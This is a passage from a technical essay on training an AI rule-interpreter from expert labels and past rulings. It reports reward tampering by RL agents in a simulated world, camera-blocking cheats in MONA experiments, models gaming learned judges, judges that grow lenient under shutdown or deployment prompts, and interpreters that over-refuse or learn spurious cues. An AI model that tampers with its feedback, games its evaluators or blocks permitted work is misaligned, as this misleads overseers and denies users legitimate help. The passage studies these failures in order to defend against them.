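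The researchers ran a two-year field experiment in which some plants kept the old system and others got a new one. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the second group and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The new system sharply reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant. Plants under the new system then cut their emissions, as Duflo and colleagues also found.

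Most of these reforms can be applied to annotators. A developer can choose them at random from outside the sales department, pay the same fee whatever the label, and have others relabel a random sample. The accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but no measurement can settle whether a subcontractor is a third party. The experiment also introduced the reforms together, so its main comparison does not show how much random assignment or the central fee would achieve alone.

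*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) offers a technical remedy for part of the problem. It studies agents whose actions can corrupt the feedback they learn from. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, a supervisor scores the other, and the agent learns only from that score. If the executed action adds some amount to whatever score the supervisor gives, that amount is the same whichever action is being scored, so on average it favours none of them and drops out of the update.

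The test used a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could push around the blocks that stored its feedback. A program trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
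| Feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The middle rows show the policy-gradient versions, which optimise approval one step at a time. Most of the improvement over standard training came with that change, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

An interpreter could use the same device by giving two independent verdicts on C, one for the software to enforce and one for the annotators to score. If a successful upload makes the annotators more generous and they raise every score by the same amount, training is unaffected. But if they score "no violation" higher because they want uploads to go through, the bias depends on the verdict being scored. That violates the method's central assumption, and the only fix is to use annotators who have no stake in whether uploads succeed.

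### Favouring text like its own

A model acting as judge can also have something like a stake. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. If the interpreter and the agent are copies of the same model, the interpreter may rate the agent's requests as more reasonable than the same requests written in another style.

*UDA* (2025) compared several judges on one dataset and found that they rated their own answers anywhere from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher than other judges did. Because some models are biased against themselves, a developer has to measure the bias before correcting it. The same paper reports that large models favour their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. Showing names reduces this bias in large models but increases it in small ones, so removing names is not a reliable fix. *Self- and Other-Labels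 Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that such labels bias judges in both directions.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference through response style and post-training data. For rule interpretation, the simplest way to limit the agent's style is to have it make requests on a fixed form, with fields for the data, the recipient and the purpose. A developer can also use an interpreter from a different model family than the agent, though models from different families share some errors.

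### Testing for disinterest

A developer who has closed all these routes can still test whether an interpreter's verdicts depend on what the agent stands to gain. The test presents the same case several times and changes only a sentence about the stakes. For C, one version could say that the agent completes its assignment if the upload goes ahead. A reversed version could assign the agent to reduce transfers, so that it succeeds if the upload stops. The table shows how often the interpreter should permit the upload, compared with its rate when the stakes are hidden.

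| Sentence added to the prompt | Disinterested | Favours the agent | Softens at any mention of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence of equal length | same | same | same |
| Agent succeeds if the upload goes ahead | same | more often | more often |
| Agent succeeds if the upload stops | same | less often | more often |

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports part of this test on three judge models. Each judge rated the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt did not mention consequences. The other three added, respectively, that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The largest drop on the main safety benchmark came under the deployment prompt, when one judge rated 23.3 per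 cent of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1 per cent. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed the effect.

The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and prompt, but averaging the individual results in their appendix gives only 0.3 to 2.6. They expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter and call the opposite result a paradox. But a judge that favoured the model under review would be lenient in all three conditions, because a "safe" verdict helps the model in each. The experiment cannot distinguish favouritism from general leniency, or either of them from the effect of a longer prompt, because it had no condition in which a harsh verdict helped the model and no neutral sentence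 for comparison.

An interpreter that ignores its input would also pass a stakes test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property unchanged and to change it when a minimal edit changes that property. So the test for C needs a control in which the facts change, such as one where the contract lets the subcontractor resell the records. The verdict should then change to "violation", regardless of how the agent's assignment is described in the prompt.

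### Knowing consequences without being paid for them

A purposivist could object that isolating the interpreter from the agent's success makes good interpretation impossible. The case for permitting the parcel delivery (B) rests on what customers want their addresses used for, so whether the delivery succeeds is nearly part of the rule's meaning.

Isolation restricts only what the reward depends on, so the interpreter can still consider that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish "value of information" from a control incentive, with a different graphical test for each. A variable has value of information if a decision-maker would do better by observing it before deciding. The prompt for B can include a forecast of what happens to the order if the carrier never gets the address, while B's reward still comes from a label.

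The people who write the labels should also judge the upload from a forecast, before anyone knows whether it improved the quarter's sales. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on what really happened. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be. At the other end, the overseer waits to see what happens and scores the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Labeling from a forecast leaves out some useful evidence, such as a later leak at the subcontractor that would show how risky such uploads are, but the company can add the leak to the facts of the next case.

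An interpreter can still be wrong even if its reward does not depend on the acting agent's success. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that had been trained separately beforehand. The models learned to earn almost the maximum reward, and when the judges did not reason before scoring, a stronger judge found severe gaming by the models. The models' results had not affected the judges' rewards, but the judges still had weaknesses that the models could find.

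Isolation can also make over-strictness worse. A completion bonus is a bad signal, but it penalises an interpreter that halts every parcel. Once the developer removes it, an interpreter that always forbids satisfies the definition. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, found a similar trade-off in a toy world where an agent pushes a box into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera. In the published reference data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs, while agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, as a real project would have to. In the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the job in only 11.9 per cent of runs. These were small pilots with at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million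 in the original work, so longer training might close much of the gap.

To stop an isolated interpreter from blocking the parcels in B, the developer has to reward it for permitting them. That reward has to be based on a label from someone who understands why the customer typed in the address and who gains nothing when the parcel leaves.

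## Expert-annotated readings as training labels

An expert label is a qualified person's written verdict on one case, and GRPO uses it as the reference answer. Labels are the most direct fidelity signal because they record what an expert thinks the rule requires. But they are expensive, and experts often disagree.

### Making a labelled set

Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, studied whether the two Czech supreme courts judge formalistically, which roughly means following a rule's wording even where it conflicts with the rule's purpose. Four law students, led by a doctoral student, labelled 272 decisions as formalistic or not. They also marked which of eight types of argument each paragraph contained.

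The first decision is which cases to label. Koref and colleagues sampled at random within periods and types of case, which suits a study of what courts do. A developer training an interpreter has more use for difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) directs experts to cases where models disagree and records the experts' decisions in a written codebook that can guide many later cases. Such disagreement does reveal ambiguous rules. When three models judged compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), most of their disagreements came from different readings of its principles. But if every model misreads the parcel carrier case (B) in the same literal way, that case never reaches an expert.

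Koref and colleagues refined their annotation instructions on more than 200 pilot decisions, adding borderline examples and phrases that usually signal each type of argument. Annotators also need to know what to do when they cannot decide. In *VIAS* (2026), two office workers judged an AI assistant's advice against workplace values and could answer "unclear" if the advice was too vague to judge. That option would suit the aggregate statistics (D), but the subcontractor upload (C) needs an "unsettled" label.

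The developer must also decide how much annotators may know about a case's outcome. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), an expert who marked the decisive facts of human rights cases already knew the court had found a violation. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, Santosh and colleagues instead had their experts predict the outcome, because people who disagree with a verdict may give distorted reasons for it.

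Measuring disagreement requires at least two independent annotators per case. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about AI agents that leak personal information, uses at least two for each training item and three for each test item, with more when they split without a clear majority. Every annotator must also write a reason. Written reasons would show whether two people who both label C a violation did so because the subcontractor is a third party or because the customers never consented.

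When the Czech annotators disagreed, a senior member of the team chose between their labels. For the overall label, the annotators first had to discuss the case and propose a solution. Koref and colleagues published each annotator's original labels alongside the final ones. The project took more than 1,000 hours, or nearly four hours for each decision in the finished set.

### Lawyers, rule authors and lay readers

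Lawyers' labels suit a developer who wants the reading that a court or privacy board would probably reach. But lawyers may bring in definitions that the rule's author never used. For example, the definition of "third party" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation excludes firms that process data on a company's behalf. A European privacy lawyer might therefore label C "no violation" without noticing that the company's own rule leaves the term undefined.

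Labels from a rule's author suit the intentionalist standard. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of 596 prompts, each with a short scoring guide. People label whether hypothetical responses comply with OpenAI's own Model Spec, and the researchers check whether a model using the guide gives the same labels. If it doesn't, a reviewer looks for the mistake in the guide, the model's reading of it or the human label.

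People who write rules have little time to label readings of them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the "gold-standard intended interpretation" was available during internal review, but that this feedback could not scale to the hundreds of thousands of rankings the project needed, so a model applied the Model Spec instead. In case C, the privacy officer had not intended any particular reading, so any label she gives is a new decision, and she should add it to the rule.

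Lay readers' labels suit the ordinary-meaning standard, which *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes as common ground among American textualists. Like surveys, they are evidence of ordinary meaning, but only if the annotators answer a question about meaning. In OpenAI's project, about 1,000 people ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, without reviewing the Model Spec. They agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure mostly measures whether people like what the Model Spec prescribes, and someone can dislike a rule while reading it correctly.

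### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts each label the same 100 cases.

| | Second expert: violation | Second expert: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: violation | 11 | 9 |
| First expert: no violation | 9 | 71 |

They agree on 82 cases, but they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Each finds a violation in 20 per cent of cases, so by chance both would say "violation" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "no violation" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the experts cover:

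κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.44

This is "moderate" on the usual verbal scale, reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026). The raw 82 per cent overstates the experts' agreement on violations because, as the table shows, both found a violation in only 11 of the 29 cases where at least one did.

The experts disagree on 18 cases, and a model that answers yes or no can match only one of them in each, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 91 per cent. A similar limit follows if every case has a right answer and each expert independently gets one in ten wrong. The experts will then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect interpreter will match each of them 90 per cent of the time. A model that matches the first expert on 97 per cent of new cases has therefore learned to predict her answers, probably including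 her mistakes. A model that always answers "no violation" scores 80 per cent, with a kappa of zero, so the useful range of scores is only about ten points wide.

Kappa can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether cited authorities supported the claims they were cited for. On one dataset, Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was −0.07, which is worse than chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.85. The paper treats this as genuine agreement, but that is too generous for training, because annotators who always answered "no violation" would get a perfect AC1. A developer needs evidence that annotators identify the same violations, and a high AC1 with a kappa near zero doesn't provide it.

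### How far legal experts agree

Xu and colleagues gave two human rights lawyers the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, along with the articles of the human rights convention that the state had allegedly violated. For each of 76 case-article pairs, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Agreement between their highlights, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 and did not exceed 0.56 for any pair. These figures measure agreement on reasons, and two lawyers can highlight different passages yet predict the same outcome.

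Some of the disagreement came from how the researchers set the task. The mean kappa was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, which are usually secondary, compared with 0.28 for the rest. The lawyers said they needed to know which allegation was the main one. Surprisingly, they agreed more on cases that had split the judges (0.34 against 0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that later rulings may have settled those questions, which would mean that labels can also go out of date.

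Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can be applied to marked passages. Krippendorff asks for at least 0.8, and accepts 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Annotators in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) marked the parts of ten judgments, those in *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) rated translations of Swiss legal texts, and those in *JUDGEBERT* (2025) judged whether a reworded sentence kept its legal meaning.

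| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Koref and colleagues | Whether a paragraph argues from case law | α = 0.95, later 0.94 |
| *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* | Which passages give background facts | α = 0.88 |
| Koref and colleagues | Whether a whole decision is formalistic | κ = 0.65 |
| *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* | Which passages contain the analysis | α = 0.57 |
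| *SwiLTra-Bench* | How good a translation of a law is | α = 0.56 |
| Koref and colleagues | Whether a paragraph argues from a rule's wording | α = 0.54, later 0.28 |
| Xu and colleagues | Which words support a predicted outcome | κ = 0.24 |
| *JUDGEBERT* | Whether a rewording keeps the legal meaning | α = 0.10 |

The coefficients and tasks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But annotators agree well when they look for something on the page, such as a cited case, and much less when they characterise an argument. Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, more examples and flowcharts for the three categories with the lowest agreement, but agreement improved only modestly. They judged most of the remaining disagreements reasonable and attributed them more to the legal concepts than to the guidelines. A developer labelling cases like C should expect similar disagreements, however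 good the instructions are.

### Human labels for AI model specifications

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used model judges in *SpecEval* to audit 16 models against their developers' published rules, and checked the judges against people. Three paid annotators labelled whether 60 responses complied with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec. Their pairwise kappas were 0.23, −0.02 and 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to the large share of compliant responses. That may well be the cause, but the labels would still be poor training data, because an interpreter would learn little from them except that most responses comply.

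The same paper reports that the model judges agreed with each annotator at least as well as the other annotators did. This test is easy to pass when the annotators barely agree with one another. The third annotator's average kappa was about zero with both the judges and the other two annotators.

An example from Ahmed and colleagues shows how the choice of interpretive standard can reverse a label. Under one statement in the Model Spec, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic safety advice with a disclaimer. When a user asked how to perform CPR on an unconscious friend, three models gave instructions, and every judge marked the responses non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the statement's narrow language over its spirit, and they blame the wording. A textualist annotator could defend the judges' label, but a purposivist would reverse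 it.

Agreement also varies from rule to rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people labelled 20 responses for each of nine requirements. On whether a response flattered the user, people agreed on 18 of the 20 responses (90 per cent). Three model judges fell well below that rate, so they have room to improve on this rule. But with only 20 responses, the true rate of human agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

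Some studies report only how well a model agrees with people. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) divided 24,720 judgments among three experts and found a kappa of 0.86 between the experts and a model. Because the experts worked on different samples, this comparison doesn't show how well they would have agreed with one another, so it doesn't indicate the most agreement one could expect from the model.

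### Majority labels, distributions and discarded cases

A developer with several labels for one case has to turn them into a reward. The simplest way is to use the majority label, but in close cases that label depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 60 per cent of all qualified readers would call C a violation, a random panel of five will still have a majority for "no violation" about 32 per cent of the time. The interpreter would then learn the minority reading as the only correct one.

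Alternatively, the developer can keep the distribution of annotators' readings as the label, but this needs many annotators, since two people can produce only shares of 0, 0.5 or 1. Annotators may also split for reasons unrelated to the rule's meaning, such as carelessness, different assumptions about the facts or different standards. The developer has to use their written reasons to remove such cases before treating the split as information about the rule.

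The third option is to discard every case on which annotators disagree. *CompOrca* (2026) shows the effect, using repeated verdicts from a model in place of several annotators. The model judged up to five times whether a response complied with a request, and the researchers dropped the example as soon as one verdict differed. Of 450 examples that people had also labelled, 300 remained, and agreement with the human labels rose from 83.3 to 92.0 per cent. Agreement rose because the researchers had removed the examples on which the model gave inconsistent verdicts, not because any labels had improved.

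Discarding the 18 disputed cases from the earlier table would leave 82 cases with perfect agreement. Only 11 of them are violations, so a model that always answers "no violation" would score 87 per cent instead of 80. The discarded cases also include most of the penumbra. The broker sale (A) would remain and C would probably be removed, so training would never reward the interpreter for recognising an unsettled case.

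The developer can avoid this by keeping disputed cases in training, with a distribution or an "unsettled" label, and scoring the agreed cases separately. *VIAS* reports such a score for its model judge, which matched 90.5 per cent of the labels on which both annotators agreed.

### How a model can game expert labels

An interpreter can match labels by learning the annotators' habits. Suppose one lawyer labels all the subcontractor cases and tends to treat foreign firms as third parties. The interpreter will learn to do the same, and it will appear accurate when tested on more of her labels. Xu and colleagues noticed a milder effect. One of their lawyers highlighted 485 words per pair on average and the other 373, and every model they tested agreed slightly more with the first, perhaps only because that lawyer's highlights were longer.

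An annotation artefact is a feature that predicts a case's label but has no bearing on the rule, and it comes from how someone wrote or collected the case. If the person inventing violations for the customer-data rule keeps writing "sold" and "secretly", the interpreter can learn to rely on those words without learning to check for consent. Real cases have artefacts too. Xu and colleagues point out that court registrars select and frame the facts in human rights judgments in their own styles. When they gave their models the text of the relevant article, the models' F1 score for predicting outcomes, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 66 to 74 per cent, but agreement between the words the models relied on and the lawyers' highlights stayed at a kappa of roughly 0.1. The models "might be right for the wrong reasons", though the method for estimating which words a model relied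 on is imperfect.

For *Is this Citation on Point?*, researchers made bad citations by corrupting good ones, and the analysts agreed strongly even on examples meant to be hard. Artificial errors like these have reliable labels, but an interpreter trained on them might learn to detect the corruption, and it would see few borderline cases.

Writing labels in advance prevents the interpreter from persuading raters, as it could if they saw its output before judging. In one part of *SpecAlign* (2026), for example, human evaluators indicated whether they agreed with scores that a model judge had already given. That was only an evaluation, but a developer who used such agreement as a reward would train the interpreter to write whatever wins agreement. The risk is greatest in cases like C, where a rater can find good reasons for either verdict and may be swayed by a confident explanation.

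### Defences and what they cost

One way to detect whether an interpreter has learned the experts' personal habits or artefacts of the training set is to test it on fresh cases, written by different people and labelled by different experts. This mostly takes experts' time, and new cases are needed repeatedly, because a developer who keeps using the same test to choose between versions of an interpreter will gradually fit the interpreter to that test. Labelling a short scenario about customer data should take much less time than labelling a Czech court decision, but lawyers charge more than students.

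In blind relabelling, a second expert labels a sample without seeing the first label or the interpreter's answer. *PrivacyAlign* uses a related safeguard, requiring annotators to submit their label and reasons before they see an AI-written comparison of the two responses. They may then revise both, so the comparison can help them catch oversights without influencing their first judgment. A developer who keeps both versions can also count how often annotators changed their answers after reading the comparison, though the count won't show whether the changes were improvements. Relabelling doubles the cost of every case in the sample, and small samples give imprecise results. *CompOrca* reports a kappa of 0.93 on 150 examples relabelled by a second person, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.87 to 0.99.

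Minimally edited pairs work best against artefacts. In the version of C where the contract lets the subcontractor resell the records, everything else stays the same, including the writing style, so only the changed fact can explain a different label. Whoever writes these pairs must know which facts matter under the rule. The edits must also vary, or the interpreter will learn that the word "resell" means "violation". The developer also needs pairs in which the edit should not change the label, and experts must check those too. In *JUDGEBERT*, annotators agreed only 26 per cent of the time on how well a rewording had preserved a sentence's legal meaning.

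## Past rulings as training labels

Courts, appeal panels and company boards have already decided many cases under written rules, so a developer can use their decisions as labels without hiring annotators. These labels also have more authority than an expert's. A lawyer who labels the subcontractor upload (C) gives an opinion about the rule, whereas the company's privacy board decides whether the upload may go ahead.

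### Outcome, holding and reasoning

Suppose that last year the board reviewed a request to send customers' addresses to a firm that prints and mails the company's catalogues. The contract barred the printer from using the addresses for anything else. The board allowed the transfer, reasoning that a firm that may use the data only on the company's instructions is not a "third party". It added that the rule exists to stop outsiders from exploiting the data.

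The outcome of this ruling is "no violation". Its holding is the legal proposition that decided the case, here the board's reading of "third party". Its reasoning is the argument for that reading. An interpreter needs the holding to apply the ruling to C, because the outcome only concerns a printer.

The outcome is the easiest part of a ruling to reward, because a program can compare the model's verdict with the board's. But a model can predict outcomes without interpreting the rules. Suppose the board allowed 45 of 50 requests from the logistics department and refused 40 of 50 from marketing. A model that uses only the department's name would get 85 of the 100 right. It would also allow every new request from logistics and refuse every one from marketing, whatever the request was for.

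Someone has to state a ruling's holding before a model can be rewarded for following it. The catalogue ruling might cover only printers, any firm whose contract forbids reuse, or every contractor, and theories of precedent differ on how tightly such a ruling binds later cases. It is also hard to label which rule a decision rests on. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and when their decisions differed, they also tended to cite different rules. One model labelled a post intolerant because it targeted Christian sentiments, and the other labelled it rude because of its crude language. A log that recorded only "removed" would not show that difference. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better in each disagreement and how well each model had supported its decision from the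 policy. Their agreement was low on both questions, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.25 respectively.

A reward for reasoning also needs a grader. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three model judges to score reasoning about human rights cases. The judges agreed with people 96 to 98 per cent of the time on whether an item occurred, but even the best judge correlated only weakly with the human ranking (0.33).

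### Distracting cues in human rights cases

Researchers have trained many models to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from the facts section of each judgment. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, examined what such models rely on. On their main dataset of about 11,000 cases, their model predicted whether the court had found any violation with an F1 score of 81 per cent, averaged over the two outcomes.

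Much of that score came from the layout of the documents. In about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases, the court had ruled the complaint inadmissible, rejecting it on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining it. The dataset labelled all of these cases "non-violation". Nearly all of them opened with a stock sentence on the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, that information was in an earlier section that the dataset left out, so the facts section began at a higher paragraph number. When T.Y.S.S and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the model's score fell from 81 to 51 per cent. Inserting the word "represented" into a case with a violation could flip the prediction.

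They then tried to remove such cues. They trained simple decision trees to find the most predictive words, and an expert on the court picked out those with no legal relevance. They also trained extra networks to recover those words, the length of the text and the accused state from the main model's internal representation of a case. Training penalised the main model whenever the extra networks succeeded, so it learned representations that made these features harder to recover. The table shows how well each version predicted outcomes, and how well the paragraphs it relied on matched those the expert had marked as relevant.

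| Version | Predicting the outcome (F1) | Matching the expert's paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | – | 28% |
| Original model | 81% | 30% |
| Trained without paragraph numbers | 83% | 32% |
| Trained against all identified distractions | 82% | 34% |

The original model predicted outcomes well, but the paragraphs it relied on matched the expert's hardly better than chance. Removing the distractions reduced accuracy by almost nothing, so no one could have detected the problem from the outcome score. The improvement in the last column is small, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that the model switched to using other cues they had not identified.

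Current language models can follow a legal argument far better than these models, which were small by today's standards, but GRPO would still reinforce any answer that used a predictive cue. T.Y.S.S and colleagues recommend comparing every predictor with simple baselines that exploit known distractions. For the privacy board, the baseline could be a small model that sees only the department and the length of the request. If that model scores nearly as well as the interpreter, matching the outcomes is little evidence that the interpreter can read the rule.

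The choice of negative cases matters too. In another of their tests, the model was given the articles of the human rights convention that the applicant had invoked and predicted which ones the court had found violated. The original model's F1, averaged over articles, was 68 per cent. It fell to 59 per cent when the only negatives were articles that the applicant had invoked without success, because rejecting articles that nobody had raised no longer improved the score.

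### Facts written after the decision

A judgment's account of the facts can also reveal its outcome. The human rights court's staff draft the facts while the case is under way, but don't finalise them until the judges have decided. According to T.Y.S.S and colleagues, the court may emphasise facts that make a case resemble a precedent or differ from it. It may also stress the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it doesn't. A model can learn to detect that emphasis, which will be absent when an agent asks permission for something nobody has yet ruled on. T.Y.S.S and colleagues cite Medvedeva and colleagues, who found that rulings are harder to predict from documents written beforehand.

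A dataset builder should therefore use the documents the decision-makers had in front of them. For the catalogue ruling, these are the original request, the printer's contract and the privacy notice. Interested parties wrote some of them, and marketing will have described its own request favourably. But these documents are still closer to what the interpreter will have to work with at run time.

### Why disputed cases are an unusual sample

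Nobody asks a privacy board to rule on the broker sale (A) or the parcel carrier (B), because everyone already knows the answers. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) makes the classic argument that cases with obvious answers don't get court rulings either.

1. Someone sues for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than a settlement.
2. If the plaintiff thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a trial is worth $60,000 to her, so she will not settle for less. If the defendant puts her chance at 40 per cent, he expects a trial to cost him $50,000 and will not pay more than that. They cannot agree, and the case goes to trial.
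3. In general, they can settle unless her estimate exceeds his by more than 20 percentage points.
4. When the evidence clearly favours one side, both estimates are close to 0 or 100 per cent, so they rarely differ that much. Near the line between winning and losing, a small difference in how the parties see the evidence can move their estimates far apart.
5. Trials therefore cluster around that line. As the parties get better at predicting courts, only the closest cases remain, and they fall about equally on either side.

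Step 5 implies that plaintiffs will win about half of trials when the parties predict outcomes well. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved this under Priest and Klein's assumptions. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, points out that the result is hard to test because there would be no trials if the parties predicted perfectly. It also reports that most other models of litigation do not support the 50 per cent prediction. But nearly all of them, and a large body of evidence, support the more basic point that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes.

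Chang found strongly suggestive evidence for Priest and Klein's model in about half a million Taiwanese observations. By contrast, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York had remarkably similar distributions, which could mean that selection matters little. It also shows that models with selection can explain the same data, so it weakens the case for selection but doesn't refute it.

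Because of how cases are selected, rulings include few clear cases and are a poor guide to how common violations are. Suppose half of the board's cases are violations but only one in fifty of the agent's ordinary requests is. If an interpreter trained on the rulings gives a request at run time an 80 per cent chance of being a violation, Bayes' rule corrects that to about 8 per cent. Even this correction assumes that ordinary violations look like disputed ones, and step 4 implies that they don't. It is safer for developers to draw a random sample of requests that never reached the board, have experts label them, and add them to the training set.

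Publication filters the cases further. Single judges decide most inadmissible complaints to the human rights court, and its public database omits these decisions. Among published cases, allegations under some articles almost always end in a finding of violation, so the share of wins can also be far from half.

### Split courts, reversals and changes in the law

When a panel splits four to three, the outcome is a single verdict that three qualified readers rejected. A dataset builder can keep the votes and train the interpreter to give that verdict a probability of 4/7, or about 57 per cent. But judges confer before voting, so their votes are not independent readings, and a dissenter may accept the majority's reading of the rule and dispute only the facts. As with splits among annotators, someone has to read the written reasons before the votes are used this way. Dissents that argue for a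 rejected reading are also useful for teaching an interpreter to list the readings a rule allows.

Two judges may decide the same case differently. *The Judge Variable* (2025) studies this by comparing specialist models, each trained on one judge's rulings, with a general model trained on similar cases from many judges. If a specialist predicts its own judge's rulings better than the general model does, it may have learned some of that judge's habits, although judges may also receive different kinds of cases. A dataset should record who decided each case, so that the developer can test the interpreter on rulings by people whose decisions were not in its training data.

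When a higher court reverses a ruling, the builder should replace that label. Some unreversed rulings are wrong too, since many losing parties never appeal.

Overruling and amendment need different treatment. If a company amends its rule to say that contractors are third parties, the catalogue ruling remains correct for the old wording, and the builder can keep it if the prompt contains that wording. If the board instead overrules the catalogue decision, the wording stays the same and the old label contradicts the new reading. For example, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, the relevant constitutional text had not changed. Training on rulings from both sides of an overruling would teach the interpreter opposite answers to nearly identical prompts. The builder has to drop or relabel the earlier rulings, but only where they depend on the holding that the court rejected.

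Splitting the data by date tests whether an interpreter can handle such changes. The developer trains it on rulings up to a certain day and tests it on later ones, whereas a random split can put rulings from the same dispute in both sets. If accuracy falls on the later rulings, the interpreter may have learned temporary cues, or the law may have changed. Cases from different periods can also differ in kind. In a dataset split by date that T.Y.S.S and colleagues used, even randomly chosen paragraphs matched the expert's 39 per cent of the time in one part and 28 per cent in the other.

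### Language models compared with judges

Training on rulings teaches an interpreter to decide as judges do, and experiments suggest that this differs from following the law as written. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had used with 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved similarly, while sympathy had influenced the judges.

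Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, but neither prompt overcame its formalism. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, infers that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts are weak evidence for that, since nobody tried to train the model on judges' decisions.

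Their follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, asked GPT-5 and 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a hypothetical car accident. A rule in Wyoming required the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota had a looser standard, under which the researchers took the correct answer to be the law of the state where both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that the judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in all of them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, and GPT-4.1 only 50. A model that always chose the law of the place where the accident happened would also score 50 per cent if the two states' cases were equally common.

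If a developer had used those judges' decisions as labels, almost half would have contradicted the researchers' answer key. The judges were not necessarily careless, since a standard leaves them some discretion and the key for South Dakota rests on an assumption about what its standard requires. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* notes that the design cannot separate the effect of having a rule or a standard from the effect of what each one prescribes. It also reports that sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time, so the earlier result may not generalise.

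Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to predict judges' decisions made them somewhat less formalistic, which Posner and Saran had not managed with GPT-4o. Giving the models precedents barely changed their answers. This need not conflict with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent, because a model that already follows a rule has no reason to change its answer when a precedent supports that rule.

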